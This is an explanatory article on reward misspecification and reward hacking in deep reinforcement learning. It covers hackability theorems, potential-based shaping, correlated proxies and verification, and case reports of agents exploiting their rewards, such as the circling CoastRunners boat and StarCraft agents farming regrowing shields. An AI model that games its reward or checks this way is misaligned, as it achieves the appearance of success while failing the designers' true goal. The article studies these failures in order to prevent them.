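# Reward Misspecification and the Difficulty of Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning in Games, Robotics and Trading

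## How a policy is trained and how its reward can be wrong

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that produce a numerical reward. Researchers have used it to play board games and video games, control robots and trade in financial markets. A designer writes a formula for the reward, or trains a second network to supply one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first network until its actions collect more of it. Nobody shows the network the right action. The formula may reward something other than what the designer wanted. The trained network is also hard to check before anyone relies on it, because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers at once.

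### The learning loop

An agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, is the trained rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The policy acts on an *environment*, such as a game, a simulator, a robot's physical surroundings or a market. At each step $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$ (such as the position of every piece on a board), the policy picks an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. This move is called a *transition*, and the agent receives a reward for it, a single number $R(s_t, a_t)$. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, together with the discount factor $\gamma$ explained below, make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical model of the problem. The model assumes that the agent sees the whole state. A robot with one camera does not, so its policy often needs some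 memory of earlier observations.

The quantity that training tries to make large is the expected discounted return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The objective is the sum of rewards from the start of a run to its final step $T$, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, averaged over the many ways the run could go. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite when a task never ends and makes early rewards count for more than late ones. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which mildly favors reaching it sooner. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward matters. Even a discount factor near 1 can give distant penalties very little weight. For a robot that acts ten times a second, $\gamma = 0.95$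 corresponds to a horizon of about two seconds, and a fall ten seconds away counts for about 0.6% of its nominal penalty.

Learning algorithms fall into two broad families, with many hybrids. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable when a better return than usual followed them. Value-based methods instead estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and then choose the action with the highest estimate. The best-known value-based method, Q-learning, corrects its estimate after every transition to a new state $s'$:

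$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate (the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best next action) and its previous one, and $\eta$ sets how far the agent moves towards the new estimate. The designer's intentions affect this update only through $r$ and $\gamma$. Anything the designer leaves out of $r$ has no effect on what the agent learns to prefer.

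In either family, the agent also has to explore by sometimes trying actions that do not currently look best. Otherwise, it may never find better ones.

For noughts and crosses, a table with one row per position can hold the whole policy, and a person could read every row. A screen of 84 by 84 grey pixels with 256 shades has too many possible images to list in a table (the count has almost 17,000 digits). Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a formula that computes an action, or an estimate of $Q$, for any input, including inputs it was not trained on. The network generalises from similar cases, which makes large problems tractable.

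A policy stored as a neural network also has no lines of code that a person could read to see its rules. In a common design, each unit of the network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs zero if the sum is negative. A network of 100 such units can have up to $2^{100}$ patterns of active and inactive units, each with its own linear formula from input to output. No single weight corresponds to a rule such as "brake for pedestrians". Each weight can affect the output in very many situations, and its effect in any one of them depends on the other weights. Someone who has all the weights can calculate what the policy does for one input at a time, but this is far from enough to know what it does in general.

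### What designers reward

In a board game the reward is usually 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. In a video game it is more often the change in the score.

A robot's reward is typically a weighted sum. In an invented example, a walking robot's reward each second is its forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.01 times the power it draws in watts, minus 10 if it falls. If the robot can walk at 0.5 metres per second on 60 watts, walking earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 each second. Lying switched off on the floor earns 0, so that is the best policy. Halving the weight on power raises the reward for walking to 0.2, which makes walking better than lying still. The weights set how much of one goal the designer would trade for another, and few designers know this to within a factor of two. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a similar sum for a network traffic controller,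 throughput minus delay minus energy cost, and points out that too large a weight on throughput can teach the controller to tolerate delays beyond the agreed limit.

A trading policy's reward may be its profit at each step, after costs. Investors also care about risk, so some designers prefer the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The ratio describes a whole period, but training requires a reward at every step, so designers substitute something like profit minus a penalty for large swings. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of what investors want, because a policy that sells insurance against rare crashes can have a high Sharpe ratio for years before a crash causes large losses.

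A reward given only for reaching the real goal is sometimes too rare to learn from. If success takes ten particular moves in a row with four choices at each, an agent acting at random succeeds about once in a million attempts, and every attempt before the first success earns the same zero. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that agents often need denser rewards to find a sparse or delayed goal within a practical amount of training. Designers respond by adding a *shaping reward* for intermediate progress, but the agent can end up pursuing that reward instead of the goal. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent given a bonus for contact with the ball may learn to touch the ball, move off and touch it again instead of playing the match. One form of shaping avoids this problem. It gives every state $s$ a number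 $\Phi(s)$ for how promising it is, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Unlike a bonus for each touch, the reward gained by approaching the ball is lost again when the agent moves away, so repeating the cycle gains nothing and the best policy stays the same.

Other goals, such as "fold the shirt neatly" or "drive considerately", are too vague to have an agreed formula, though people recognise the result when they see it. A *learned reward model*, a network trained on people's judgements to score behaviour, can replace the missing formula, but it also learns the errors in those judgements. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that the judgements may be noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context.

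### Misspecification and hacking

The *true objective* is what the designer wants achieved, whether or not it is written down, and the *proxy reward* is the signal the policy trains on. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) states that practical rewards in driving, robotics and games rely on proxies.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines *reward misspecification* as a proxy's failure to preserve the true objective's ordering of better and worse. The proxy's values can differ from the true objective's if the order is the same, so doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. In an invented example, a warehouse robot is meant to move parcels from a conveyor belt to a rack, and it receives a reward of 1 each time it sets a parcel down on the rack. One policy stores 40 parcels an hour and earns 40. Another spends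 the hour lifting the same parcel off the rack and putting it back 300 times, which earns 300 but stores only one parcel. The proxy ranks the second policy higher even though it does the job worse, and this error is in the reward before any training begins.

*Reward hacking* occurs when training produces a policy that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true objective. A misspecified reward can be harmless as long as the learner is too weak, or too unlucky, to find such a policy, so a better learning algorithm may make the results worse.

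Definitions of reward hacking differ slightly between papers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it much as above, as doing well by the proxy and poorly by the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* defines it as any case where the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward for some state and action. That seems too broad, because adding 1,000 to every reward in a game of fixed length would create such an overestimate everywhere without changing the best policy. The first definition, which is based on behaviour, is more useful for judging experiments, although it does not specify how poor the performance must be. Theorists also ask whether a given proxy is *hackable*, meaning that some change of policy could raise the proxy while lowering the true return.

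### Four faults that look alike

Suppose the warehouse robot is trained in a simulator and then installed, but spends its shift in front of the rack and stores almost nothing. At least four faults could cause this.

**A wrong reward.** The robot earns 1 per placement and shuffles one parcel on and off the rack, as above.

A policy can learn the wrong behavior from a sound reward if the simulator is flawed. For example, a robot may be rewarded once for each parcel it stores, but a bug in the simulator lets a parcel pushed fast enough pass through the rack's side wall and land on the shelf. A policy that learns to exploit this bug will make the real robot ram parcels into the rack's steel wall.

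Training can fail to find the best policy even when the reward and simulator are both sound. For example, if the reward penalizes collisions and every approach to the rack early in training ends in one, the policy may learn to wait at a safe distance and never learn that a careful approach would earn more reward.

Distribution shift occurs when a policy is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. For example, a robot learned to pick up stiff cardboard boxes, but the warehouse has since switched to soft plastic bags. The bags slip out of the gripper, and the robot keeps trying to pick them up.

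These faults need different remedies. Longer training may fix the robot that waits, but it will only make the other robot better at shuffling, and a new reward won't fix the problem with plastic bags. Measuring the proxy and the true objective separately, both in training and in use, helps considerably in telling the faults apart.

| Fault | Proxy reward in training | True objective in training | True objective in use | Check that helps to separate it |
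|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | High | Low | Low | Count stored parcels separately from the reward |
| Flawed simulator | High | High by the simulator's own count | Low | Repeat the same actions on the real machine |
| Best policy not found | Low | Low | Low | See whether a hand-written policy earns more |
| Distribution shift | High | High | Low in the new situations | Compare the inputs in training with those in use |

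Bista recommends checks like these before changing the algorithm. One such check is to run simple scripted policies through the simulator to see whether they produce impossible results. The table lists faults separately, but real projects can have two or three at once.

The line between a wrong reward and a flawed simulator is also partly a matter of convention. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates exploits of the scoring rules from exploits of an under-constrained environment, but acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy because rewards and constraints together specify the task. The designer of the leaky rack could repair its wall or give no reward for parcels that came through it.

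*Goal misgeneralisation* is a special case of distribution shift that is easy to confuse with reward hacking. It occurs when a deployed agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its training reward encoded. For example, a robot trained to carry parcels to a rack that was always at the north end of the hall may, in a mirrored hall, carry every parcel to the north wall. The reward was correct, but going to the rack and going north earned the same reward during training.

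### Testing, verification and certification

*Testing* means running the policy in situations chosen at random or found by deliberate search, and recording what happens. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues list three tasks: finding disturbances that make a system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. They treat the system as a black box inside a simulator, because formal proof is often infeasible and real-world trials can be too dangerous. A test that finds a failure shows that the policy can fail, at least in the simulator, but even a thousand runs without a failure don't rule out one in the next run.

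*Verification* checks, by proof or by statistics, whether a policy satisfies a *property*, which is a precise statement such as "the policy never accelerates towards an obstacle". A proof attempt can reveal boundary regions that need more testing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a failed test can also expose a wrong assumption in the formal model.

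Software engineers use "verification" a little differently. *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the ISO 24765 vocabulary, in which verification concerns whether a team is building the system correctly, and *validation* concerns whether it is the right system to build. This distinction matters here because a property, like a reward, can be misspecified. For example, a proof that the warehouse robot never drops a parcel also holds for the robot that shuffles one parcel around all day.

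*Certification* is a decision by an authorised body that the evidence for a system meets a rule or standard. In aviation, the authorities are the FAA in the United States and EASA in the European Union. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) found that their emerging frameworks for machine learning still differed. EASA's first proposal on AI leaves reinforcement learning to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

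A policy is harder to check than an image classifier, even when the two networks are the same size, because a policy's action helps determine its next input. A classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) stress in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that small errors can therefore accumulate, so a policy that passes a check at every step may still end in a collision. For example, a cart taking ten steps a second could stay within its steering tolerance at each step but drift 2 millimetres to the left every time, which would use up a 30-centimetre safety margin in 15 seconds.

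Verifiers therefore distinguish *open-loop* checks, which examine only the network's outputs for a given set of inputs, from *closed-loop* checks, which follow the policy and its environment together over time. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) makes this distinction. An open-loop check can prove that the network never picks "forward" when an obstacle is dead ahead, for any sensor noise up to a stated size. Proving that the cart avoids obstacles requires a closed-loop check, which needs a model of how the cart moves. The calculation grows quickly with the number of steps, and an error in the model undermines the conclusion.

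Policies are also hard to test on recorded data. One set of labelled photographs can test any number of classifiers, but a recording of one policy's experience shows only the consequences of that policy's actions, and a different policy would have reached different situations. This is a particular problem in trading, where past prices are plentiful but do not reflect the orders that the new policy would have placed.

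No single kind of study covers all of this. A theorem can prove which proxies can be hacked, given its assumptions. Case reports show that a failure can happen but give little evidence of how often, while audits of rewards people have written give a frequency for the rewards examined. To test whether a particular flaw causes a particular failure, experimenters introduce the flaw and compare the results with and without it. Simulated markets can show how trading agents affect prices and one another, while a *backtest*, a simulation on recorded prices, estimates what a policy would have earned if its own orders had not affected the market. For a finished policy, tests can find failures, a proof can rule them out within a stated model, and monitoring during use records how the policy handles situations that nobody selected.

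## What theory proves about imperfect rewards

The warehouse robot's reward failed because it ranked shuffling one parcel above storing forty. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for most sets of policies, a proxy simpler than the true objective will rank some worse policy above a better one, unless the proxy is useless for training or ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does. Other theorems show how to add a bonus to the reward safely, or bound the damage when the trained policy stays close to a known one.

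### Hackable pairs of rewards

Take a true reward $R$, a proxy $\tilde R$ and a set of policies $\Pi$. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to $\Pi$ if it contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi') > J_{\tilde R}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_R(\pi') < J_R(\pi),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected discounted return under reward $R$. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy may still tie two policies that the true reward separates.

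Two kinds of unhackable proxy are of little interest. A *trivial* reward gives every policy the same return, so it can't guide training. An *equivalent* reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward, so it is about as hard to write down.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either room the proxy counts. If the proxy also omits the bedroom, it becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward.

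The proxy that counts two rooms is safe only while the robot follows a fixed plan. If the robot may also act at random, it could clean only the attic, on half of all days, and earn an average of 0.5 on both rewards. Cleaning only the kitchen, every day, earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The worse policy therefore scores higher on the proxy. This matters because many deep reinforcement learning methods train *stochastic* policies, which assign a probability to each action.

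The general theorem has a short geometric explanation. Let $N_\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. The return is then a weighted sum of these visit counts:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, N_\pi(s,a).$$

Each policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward is an arrow in that space pointing towards higher returns. Let $u$ and $\tilde u$ be the arrows for the true reward and the proxy, after removing any part along which no policy can move and scaling both to length 1. If the angle between them is $\theta$, a small step in the direction $\tilde u - u$ changes the proxy return in proportion to $1 - \cos\theta$ and the true return in proportion to $-(1 - \cos\theta)$. The proxy return therefore rises and the true return falls, unless the arrows point the same way.

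Skalse and colleagues proved that if a set of policies contains an open subset, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable on that set only if they are equivalent. An open subset includes, for each of its policies, every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. The argument needs this so that a small step from one policy lands on another policy in the set. Because returns are linear in the visit counts, if two rewards' returns increase in the same direction around one policy, they do so everywhere.

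The set of all stochastic policies contains an open subset, and so do the set of policies whose return is within a fixed margin of the best and the set of almost deterministic policies. Considering only good policies therefore doesn't fix an imperfect proxy.

### Finite sets of policies and imperfect simulators

The conclusion changes if the set of policies is finite, as is the set of all deterministic policies in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Every true reward then has an unhackable proxy that is non-trivial and not equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues find one by gradually rotating the true reward, treated as a vector, until it points the opposite way. During the rotation, two policies that the true reward ranks differently first become tied, just before their order would reverse. The reward at that point ties some policies but puts none in the wrong order.

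*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to the original theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. This excludes any pair of policies, since two points always lie on a line. A reward can only rank two policies correctly, rank them wrongly or tie them, and none of these is a useful simplification.

The finite case offers limited reassurance. The construction starts from the true reward, which the designer usually can't write down. Even an environment with 10 states and 4 actions has over a million deterministic policies, and a proxy has to order all of them acceptably. Because a neural network's weights have limited precision, a computer can represent only finitely many policies, but they are so densely packed that a proxy would need to be almost perfectly aligned with the true reward to be unhackable.

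*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theory from flawed rewards to flawed simulators. A simulator is *exploitable* if one policy has a higher return than another in the simulator but a lower return in the real environment. The impossibility result carries over to sets of policies that contain an open subset, but the guarantee for finite sets does not. The proof of that guarantee rotates the reward vector, which doesn't work for simulators because transition probabilities affect which states each policy visits, so returns are not linear in them. For some tasks and finite sets of policies, every pair of transition models that is neither trivial nor equivalent is exploitable.

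### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed the form of shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. With $\Phi(s)$ as the *potential* of state $s$, the bonus for each move is

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

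The sum telescopes because the potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. The remaining term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero in a task that never ends, and the designer should make it zero in a task that ends by setting the potential of each final state to zero. Every policy's return from a given starting state then changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

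Other bonuses can create profitable loops. Suppose an agent can finish a game immediately for a prize of 5, or stay and collect a 1-point bonus every 10 steps for as long as it likes. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses are worth

$$0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20} + 0.99^{30} + \dots = \frac{0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx \frac{0.9044}{0.0956} \approx 9.5.$$

The best policy is to never finish. At a discount factor of 0.95, the same loop is worth only about 1.5, so the agent should take the prize. Raising the discount factor to make the agent more far-sighted can therefore make looping the best policy without changing the reward.

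We can instead replace the bonus with a potential of 1 in the state where the agent used to collect it and 0 everywhere else. Entering that state earns 0.99. Leaving on the next step loses 1, which is discounted to 0.99 because it comes one step later, so the gain and loss cancel exactly.

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives a similar example without discounting. A cyclist loses 1 for every move and receives 100 at the goal. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, going forward gains 2 and going back loses 1, so the cyclist can gain 1 per round trip forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, going back carries an extra penalty of 3, and the round trip loses 2, the same as without a bonus.

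Ng and colleagues also proved that only the potential form is safe for every environment and original reward, although other bonuses can be harmless in a particular game, as the loop at 0.95 shows. The potential form also accounts for the equivalent rewards in the hackability theorem. When the discount factor is below 1 and rewards are averaged over possible next states, a proxy ranks all stochastic policies correctly if and only if it is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a potential-based term.

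Shaping can change the speed of learning. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several algorithms, a learner with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one without them whose initial estimates of $Q$ already include the potentials. A good potential is therefore a good first guess about which states are promising, but it does not correct an original reward that was wrong.

### Why an accurate reward model can mislead

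A further problem with a learned reward model is that its designer can judge it only by its errors on data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) examines how a reward model with low training error can still produce a policy with high regret. *Regret* is the true return of the best policy minus that of the trained policy.

For example, suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward model is exactly right except in one situation, where it predicts 1 but the true reward is 0. If that situation makes up one in every thousand recorded steps, the model's average error on the recorded data is only 0.001. Suppose also that the best policy earns a true reward of 0.8 per step. If the robot can stay in the misjudged situation, training will favour a policy that does so, because the model predicts a reward of 1 per step. That policy's true reward is 0, so its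 regret is 0.8 per step, the largest possible in this example.

Average error depends on how often a situation appears in the data, whereas regret depends on how often the new policy visits it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes optimising against a learned reward as a form of distribution shift. More data of the same kind may not help much. If the misjudged situation is ten times rarer, the average error falls to 0.0001 but the regret stays the same.

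Low error does limit regret if the data cover every combination of state and action. Suppose each combination makes up at least a fraction $m$ of the data, and the average error is $e$. No single error can then exceed $e/m$. The proxy can overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best policy by at most this much each per step, so regret is at most $2e/m$ per step. With 1,000 combinations in equal proportion, an average error of 0.001 gives a bound of 2, which is too loose to be useful for rewards between 0 and 1. An error of 0.00001 gives 0.02, which is fairly tight. For a robot that sees camera images, though, no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so $m$ is effectively zero.

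### Proxies that correlate only under familiar behaviour

Nearly every proxy, including ones that work well, is hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to how people choose rewards. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind, such as typical human driving, and picks a signal that correlates with the true objective under that behaviour.

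One definition of reward hacking uses a *base policy* $\pi_0$ to represent ordinary behaviour. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes signals that were never sensible, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. The comparison with the base policy sets a threshold for how bad the result has to be, which looser definitions lack.

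One example is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars influence the flow of many human drivers. The true objective is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates well with the objective under ordinary driving. But a policy trained on average speed blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. Ordinary drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp, so the correlation measured on their behaviour does not reveal this failure.

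Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the true improvement over the base policy:

$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi) - J_{\tilde R}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here the returns are averages per step, weighted by the discount, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is zero when they are identical and grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the base policy rarely goes.

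Suppose the correlation is 0.9 and training improves the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2 = 4$, the true reward must improve by at least 0.7 standard deviations. If $\chi^2 = 25$, the bound is about −0.75, so a loss is no longer ruled out. The same proxy gain is therefore weaker evidence of a true improvement when the policy behaves less like the base policy. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, penalising the difference in visits that $\chi^2$ measures during training kept the true reward above the base policy's.

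The new policy must do more than choose similar actions in each state, because small differences can add up, as they did for the drifting cart. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that, in general, almost every penalty based only on differences in action probabilities fails to give a comparable guarantee.

The bound also requires the new policy to avoid every state and action that the base policy never visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) points out that the correlation does not constrain the true reward there, so it could be arbitrarily low. Their method trains the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation.

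A weakness of this definition is that whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy. A warehouse robot that shuffles all day and stores a single parcel is hacking its reward if the previous robot stored 10 parcels an hour, but counts as an improvement if the previous robot stored none. The definition therefore suits cases with a competent existing policy better than training from scratch.

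### Means rewarded as ends

Some reward errors occur because the designer, or the people whose judgements train a reward model, give credit for steps towards the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) showed that even a small amount of this credit can ruin a policy.

The example has three states. The *common state* gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. The agent then reaches the *instrumental goal*, an unpleasant but necessary stage with a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward $M$ and returns the agent to the common state.

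Let $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. An agent that always tries to move earns an average true reward of about 0.97 per step. Suppose a designer raises the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to 5 because it leads somewhere good. Staying there now earns 5 per step on this proxy, while moving on earns only about 1.03, because the agent must then wait a long time in the common state. The best policy for the proxy therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get. Any proxy reward above about 0.99 at the instrumental goal, 1% of the reward at the terminal goal, has this effect.

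Marklund and colleagues describe the error as a blend. Let $V_*(s)$ be the value of a state, meaning the future reward to expect from it under the best policy, relative to the long-run average. A proxy *conflates* reward and value if, up to scale and an added constant, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,R(s) + \beta\, V_*(s)$$

for some $\beta$ above zero. They proved that for any fixed amount of conflation, however small, the best policy for the proxy gets the worst possible true reward once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

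People's choices can produce this error even when every choice is sensible. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but a common method of reward learning assumes that people compare only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues proved that, under a simple model of such choices between single moves, the method learns the value function instead of the reward, even with unlimited data. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder it needed to use to fetch a key.

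$V_*$ is an excellent potential for reward shaping, because *changes* in it show immediately whether a move was good. But using $V_*$ itself as a reward at every step rewards the agent for staying in a promising state.

Marklund and colleagues proved the extreme result only for the three-state example. They expect similar problems when the agent can't revisit the real goal often but can easily remain in a promising state with little true reward. Many tasks that end when the agent succeeds fit that description.

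### Do real learners reach the bad policies?

An engineer could object that these theorems cover every policy in a huge set, while a training run passes through a few thousand at most. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies in the wrong order, and the learner may never encounter that pair. Skalse and colleagues concede much of this, noting that their definition also counts pairs in which the better policy has a low proxy return. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that its proxy reward for doing so is too low.

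The theorem also doesn't show how much true return could be lost. If the proxy's arrow is 1 degree away from the true reward's, $1 - \cos\theta$ is about 0.00015. The pair is hackable, but the harmful step used in the proof barely reduces true return.

A learner tends to move along the proxy's arrow, not in the direction $\tilde u - u$ that does the harm in the proof. If the proxy's arrow is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, an unconstrained step along it raises both returns. But Karwowski and colleagues explain that visit counts have limits, because time spent on one activity is unavailable for another. When the learner reaches such a limit, it has to turn and follow the boundary, and the new direction can lower the true return.

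In a simplified version of the warehouse robot example, let $x$ be the share of each hour that the robot spends storing parcels properly and $y$ the share that it spends shuffling, with the rest idle. The proxy is $40x + 300y$ and the true objective is $40x + y$. An idle robot that follows the steepest increase in the proxy does more of both until it has no idle time left, at about $x = 0.12$ and $y = 0.88$. This raises the proxy from 0 to 269 and the true objective from 0 to 5.6 parcels an hour. After that, the robot can raise the proxy only by replacing storage with shuffling, which brings the proxy up to 300 and the true objective down to 1. A check halfway through training would have shown both improving.

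Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such a reversal occurs by optimising proxies with increasing strength in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and random transition tables. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They drew the rewards at random and computed the policies with an exact method instead of deep learning, so the figure does not estimate how often reversals occur with rewards that engineers write. But the experiments show that a learner can reach a harmful policy just by increasing its proxy reward, without searching every possible policy.

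The objection therefore weakens the hackability theorem as a prediction, but the theorem still limits what a designer can guarantee. Inspecting a reward formula can't show that optimising it is safe for every stochastic policy, unless the formula is equivalent to the true reward. Without that equivalence, a guarantee can cover only a restricted set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), for instance, proves unhackability for only two policies, a reference policy and the optimal policy for the repaired reward. That may be all a user needs at the end of training, but the proof doesn't cover the policies that training produces in between.

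The objection is much weaker for profitable loops and means rewarded as ends, because the bad policy is simple and easy to find. In the three-state example, the agent only has to stay where it is. The objection doesn't apply to potential-based shaping, which shifts every policy's return equally, so its guarantee holds whichever policies the learner reaches. For learned rewards and correlated proxies, the result depends on which policies training reaches, and engineers can partly measure this by comparing the trained policy's visits with those in the data or those of the base policy. Skalse and colleagues recommend treating reward learning as a way to obtain a policy in a safe, controlled setting, and validating that policy before deployment.

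## Case reports from games and robot laboratories

A theorem can show that a reward is hackable, but not that a training run will reach the policies that exploit it. Researchers have seen training runs reach such policies in many experiments, but for years they mostly shared the stories by word of mouth. *AI Finds A Way*, by Aaron Dharna and colleagues, collects 26 of these stories. Sixteen are new first-hand accounts from the people who ran the experiments, and the other ten come from interviews, blog posts and papers.

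### How the stories were chosen

Dharna and colleagues asked on social media and in their professional networks for cases where AI had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They also wrote to researchers they thought had a story, including some who had told one over drinks at a conference. They mostly left out staged tests of whether a system would misbehave.

Stories gathered through a call for surprises can't show how often such failures happen. Suppose researchers carry out a million training runs and one in 10,000 goes wrong in a memorable way. That yields 100 stories, enough for a paper. If one run in 100 went wrong, there would be 10,000 stories, but the paper might look the same. Dharna and colleagues' conclusion that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI may well be right, but these stories can't establish it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues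 (2020) report in *Specification gaming* that their earlier list had reached about 60 examples. It has the same limitation because they built it from older lists and volunteers' contributions.

Some failures are also missing from case reports, because people cannot report flaws they never noticed, and few write up dull ones they fixed quickly.

### Flaws in the reward

The best-known case is the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which people try to finish first, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) used the score as the reward, on the assumption that it would reflect finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats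 and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. This strategy depended on the layout of the course as much as on the scoring rule, because circling would have scored nothing after the first circle if the targets had not reappeared.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted AI controls the other. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the default reward as 1 per point of damage, 10 per kill and 200 for a win. Protoss units have shields that regrow when they are not under attack. Mikayel Samvelyan recalls in *AI Finds A Way* that the agents passed up chances to kill these units, let the shields recover and then shot the shields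 down again. At these reward values, shooting down 200 points of regrown shield gives the same reward as winning the battle.

In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player must descend through about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. Agents win far too rarely to learn from wins alone, so researchers usually train them on the game's score, which also rises when they kill monsters or collect gold. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 contest learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there.

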